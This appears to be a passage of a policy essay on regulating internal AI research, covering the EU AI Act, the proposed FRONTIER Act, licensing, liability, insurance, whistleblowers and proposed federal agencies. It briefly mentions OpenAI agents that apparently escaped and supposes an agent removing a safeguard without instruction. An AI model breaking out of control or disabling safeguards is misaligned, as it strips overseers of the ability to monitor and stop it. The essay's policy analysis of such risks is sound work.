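The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. For example, the code calls for companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue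 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This gives regulators much more leverage than a research grant does, because few developers want to give up European customers. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. If a company released a model in Europe and also used it for research, regulators could argue that its risk assessment should cover both uses. They would have a weaker case if the company used its best model only internally. The Act's preamble mentions models "training other models" as a possible source of risk, but the law sets no limit on how far a company may automate its research.

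### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the federal government more power over internal use than any of these laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, all limited to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begun to:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
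|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish a framework, have a yearly audit and report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a federally licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

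Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and would have to state whether it involved internal use. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that an earlier draft allowed 15 days and that three of the four kinds of reportable incident do not require harm. One of those three is "loss of control" of a model, so the bill would probably have covered OpenAI's escaped agents. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company whose agents had broken out could say that it never lost control because it could have switched them off.

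The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about another federal framework that also relied on the phrase "critical safety incident". It notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Without one, lawyers could spend weeks deciding whether a 72-hour deadline has started, and the deadline would be of little use.

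The bill's strongest provision would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting the full 45 days of a provisional order could cost $450 million.

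These orders probably wouldn't be available for the slower dangers of automated research. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a company's staff gradually stopped understanding its research, there might be no such incident until it was too late. The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so if the Secretary refused to act, no other federal agency could do so on that ground.

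The tiers also leave a gap for companies that sell nothing. One that lived on investors' money and kept its models for its own research would not be "large", even if it spent billions. It would have to report critical safety incidents but would need no framework or audit. Commerce could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so a developer that learned to train a powerful model with less computing could fall outside the law altogether.

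Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which biologists find hard to do even for a single experiment. The bill would give verifiers some reason to be strict, because the government could revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Companies that ignored the verification or reporting rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

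### Would federal law replace the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. It targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and help enforce the federal penalties. The Illinois audits might then never begin, but companies would face similar audits under federal law.

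An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have replaced such laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's framework requirements closely tracked the state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the draft also included independent audits and $100 million a year for CAISI. Industry objected to the audits as "aggressive", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

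The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. That month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate bipartisan safety bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse).

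The AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower but is the only one of these reporting measures that names automated AI research. Besides setting the seven-day deadline for developers, it would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats, according to the business news site PYMNTS. The bill would give officials earlier warning but no new power to stop the research.

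### Licences, contracts, lawsuits and whistleblowers

**Licensing** would require a company to get permission before it acted, reversing the usual order. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The Department of Energy would have to test the most powerful models before they could go on sale. This comes close to a licence, but a company could use a model in its own research for months before applying. A licence for training or for the first internal use would close that gap, but it would also give officials much more control over when research happens.

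**Government purchasing** is the nearest substitute for a grant condition. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless the developer allowed audits of its internal research, and a developer that made a false statement in the contract could be liable under the False Claims Act. Congress wouldn't need to pass a new law for every such contract. But the company could decline the contract, and an agency that depended on the model might be reluctant to cancel the contract. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases, so a large state could still require audits this way even if the Act overrode its safety law.

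The federal government has already used funding as leverage in AI policy, but against states. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes a December 2025 order under which states could lose access to part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme if the administration considered their AI laws too burdensome.

**Liability** already applies to some internal deployment. If a company's agents break into someone else's computers, the victim can sue, even if the model was never on sale. But nobody can sue until someone is harmed, and a research team that no longer understands its work may harm nobody for years. The damage from a very large disaster could also exceed what the company can pay. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost, so the threat of lawsuits would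 not make them careful enough.

Insurance could help, because an insurer would want to know about the danger before anyone sued. Ball suggests that insurers could refuse to cover a developer unless an independent organisation had verified its safety practices. This could start without a new law. But he warns that the checks might become a formality, that the industry might capture the verifiers, and that the cost might keep new companies out. Insurers also have little experience to help them price a catastrophe that has never happened.

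**Whistleblowers** may be the best source of information on internal research, since outsiders can't see it. SB 53 protects certain employees who report company activities that they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or break the law. IFP thinks this protection could apply to automated research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations or dangers to the public.

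But protection only helps someone who has noticed a problem. An engineer who no longer reads his agents' code may have nothing specific to report, and as companies automate more of the work, fewer people will see it done. Unlike the technician in Lind's laboratory, he also usually couldn't expect a share of a fraud settlement.

### A federal agency with auditors inside the companies

Two more ambitious proposals would create a regulator with powers over the whole life of a model. Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, as he described it in September, would create an agency to write safety rules and license both training and deployment. According to Stan, independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. The agency would also regulate advanced chips and set standards for sealed test environments and shutdown controls. Companies would need extensive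 liability insurance before releasing a model.

Khanna would make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, logs or shutdown controls, or to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. This would make staff think carefully before removing an inconvenient safeguard. The outcome is less clear if an agent removes one without being told to, because the engineer who started the agent might truthfully say that he hadn't disabled anything. Prosecutors would need a rule about when people are responsible for what their agents do.

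The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set up a cabinet-level department to monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Advanced development would pause until the department had rules and a review process. Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the rules, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

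ABC News reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. It also says the bill is unlikely to pass. Very harsh penalties can be hard to use, since a prosecutor may hesitate to destroy a company over a disputed reading of "precursor". They might also make staff less willing to admit mistakes, and auditors depend on those admissions. The sponsors could answer that a company expecting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars would treat fines as an ordinary business expense.

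The choice of regulator is a separate dispute. IFP wants to avoid creating an apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. It also thinks any intervention should do little harm if the feared risks never appear, a standard that a pause on advanced development would not meet. Ball's doubts about official standards apply more to the agency's power to write technical rules than to Khanna's embedded auditors, because auditors can start by checking whether a company keeps the promises it has already made.

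The outcome may depend on politics. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that members of the incoming Congress want heavy regulation but would have to get it past a president who prefers a light touch. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Londono welcomes this as a chance for modest rules, but people who think the danger is close will see it as an unacceptable delay.

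### What happens if the work moves

Regulating companies in one country may push the work to others. IFP warns that enforcing limits only in the United States could put American developers at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. It therefore combines its proposals with tighter chip controls, better intelligence on foreign AI and preparations for an agreement that both sides could verify. The Khanna and Sanders–Casar bills also call for international agreements and export controls.

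The life-science policy's ban on funding research in countries of concern keeps American money out of dangerous foreign experiments but doesn't stop the experiments. It also removes the grant conditions that gave the United States some influence over them. That influence was weak in Wuhan, where NIH could demand a report if a virus grew too well but couldn't obtain the notebooks. In 2023 HHS barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years, and after that NIH had little leverage to back even a request for the notebooks. The New Atlantis argues that a ban on federal funding can't solve the problem of foreign laboratories that don't follow American standards.

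Research can also move within a country, such as from a federally funded laboratory to a privately funded one. Similarly, AI research could move outside the rules if a developer gave part of it to a contractor below the threshold, or if a new company recruited a regulated company's staff. Khanna's agency would focus on four named companies, so a fifth might have an advantage until the agency expanded its focus.

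Frontier AI is in one respect harder to move abroad than a virology experiment, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, while a few researchers with a modest laboratory can alter a virus. Governments can see where large data centres are and restrict who buys the chips. Laws can also apply to companies that move abroad. The FRONTIER Act covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would make it difficult for an American company to avoid the law by opening an office abroad. Europe's rules depend on where a developer's customers are, so a developer can't avoid them by moving if it still wants to sell in Europe.

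Neither approach works well against a foreign company that uses its best model internally and doesn't need American chips or customers. An international agreement would be most useful for such companies, but also hardest to check. There is still good reason to regulate domestic companies, since a domestic accident can do harm whatever foreign rivals are doing. But this gap in enforcement favours rules that take little time to follow, such as incident reports and audits, over a long pause by one country.

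### Rules that the public never agreed to

Even a well-enforced rule can fail if people don't accept how it was made. The New Atlantis attributes the virologists' defeat to this lack of acceptance. For years, scientists and officials debated gain-of-function research mostly among themselves, in technical terms of risks and benefits. When Marc Lipsitch presented estimates of the danger at a 2015 workshop, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier said he would prefer "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense".

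The dispute was over how much risk everyone else should bear. People can refuse to join a drug trial, but they can't opt out of the risk of a pandemic that starts in a laboratory. The New Atlantis concludes that this was always a political question, which expertise alone could not settle. After COVID-19, many people no longer trusted the experts to settle it. Experts had spent years on the 2024 policy, but President Trump ordered it revised or replaced the day before it took effect, and the virologists who had defended their research were sidelined.

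Automated AI research exposes outsiders to risk in a similar way. Companies have written their own thresholds, sometimes with advice from evaluators, and most of the public had no part in this. IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to shift resources across an industry. It also fears that people who feel ignored will eventually support crude measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

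The virologists' story is only one case, and a pandemic that killed millions might have overturned any policy, however carefully officials had consulted the public. The government also asked for public comments before issuing the 2024 rules. Wider participation might have produced a stricter policy, a looser one or no agreement.

The record suggests that laws last longer than executive policies. The select agent law of 2002 has stayed in force under every president since, while the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies are all gone. A future president could also replace the 2026 policy. Part of the difference may be that registering dangerous microbes is less controversial than banning experiments. But the law is also harder to undo, because Congress would have to vote to repeal it. A law on automated AI research would need support from both parties to survive a veto, and its opponents would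 probably weaken it. If it passed, companies could be more confident that the rules they were preparing for would still exist after the next election.
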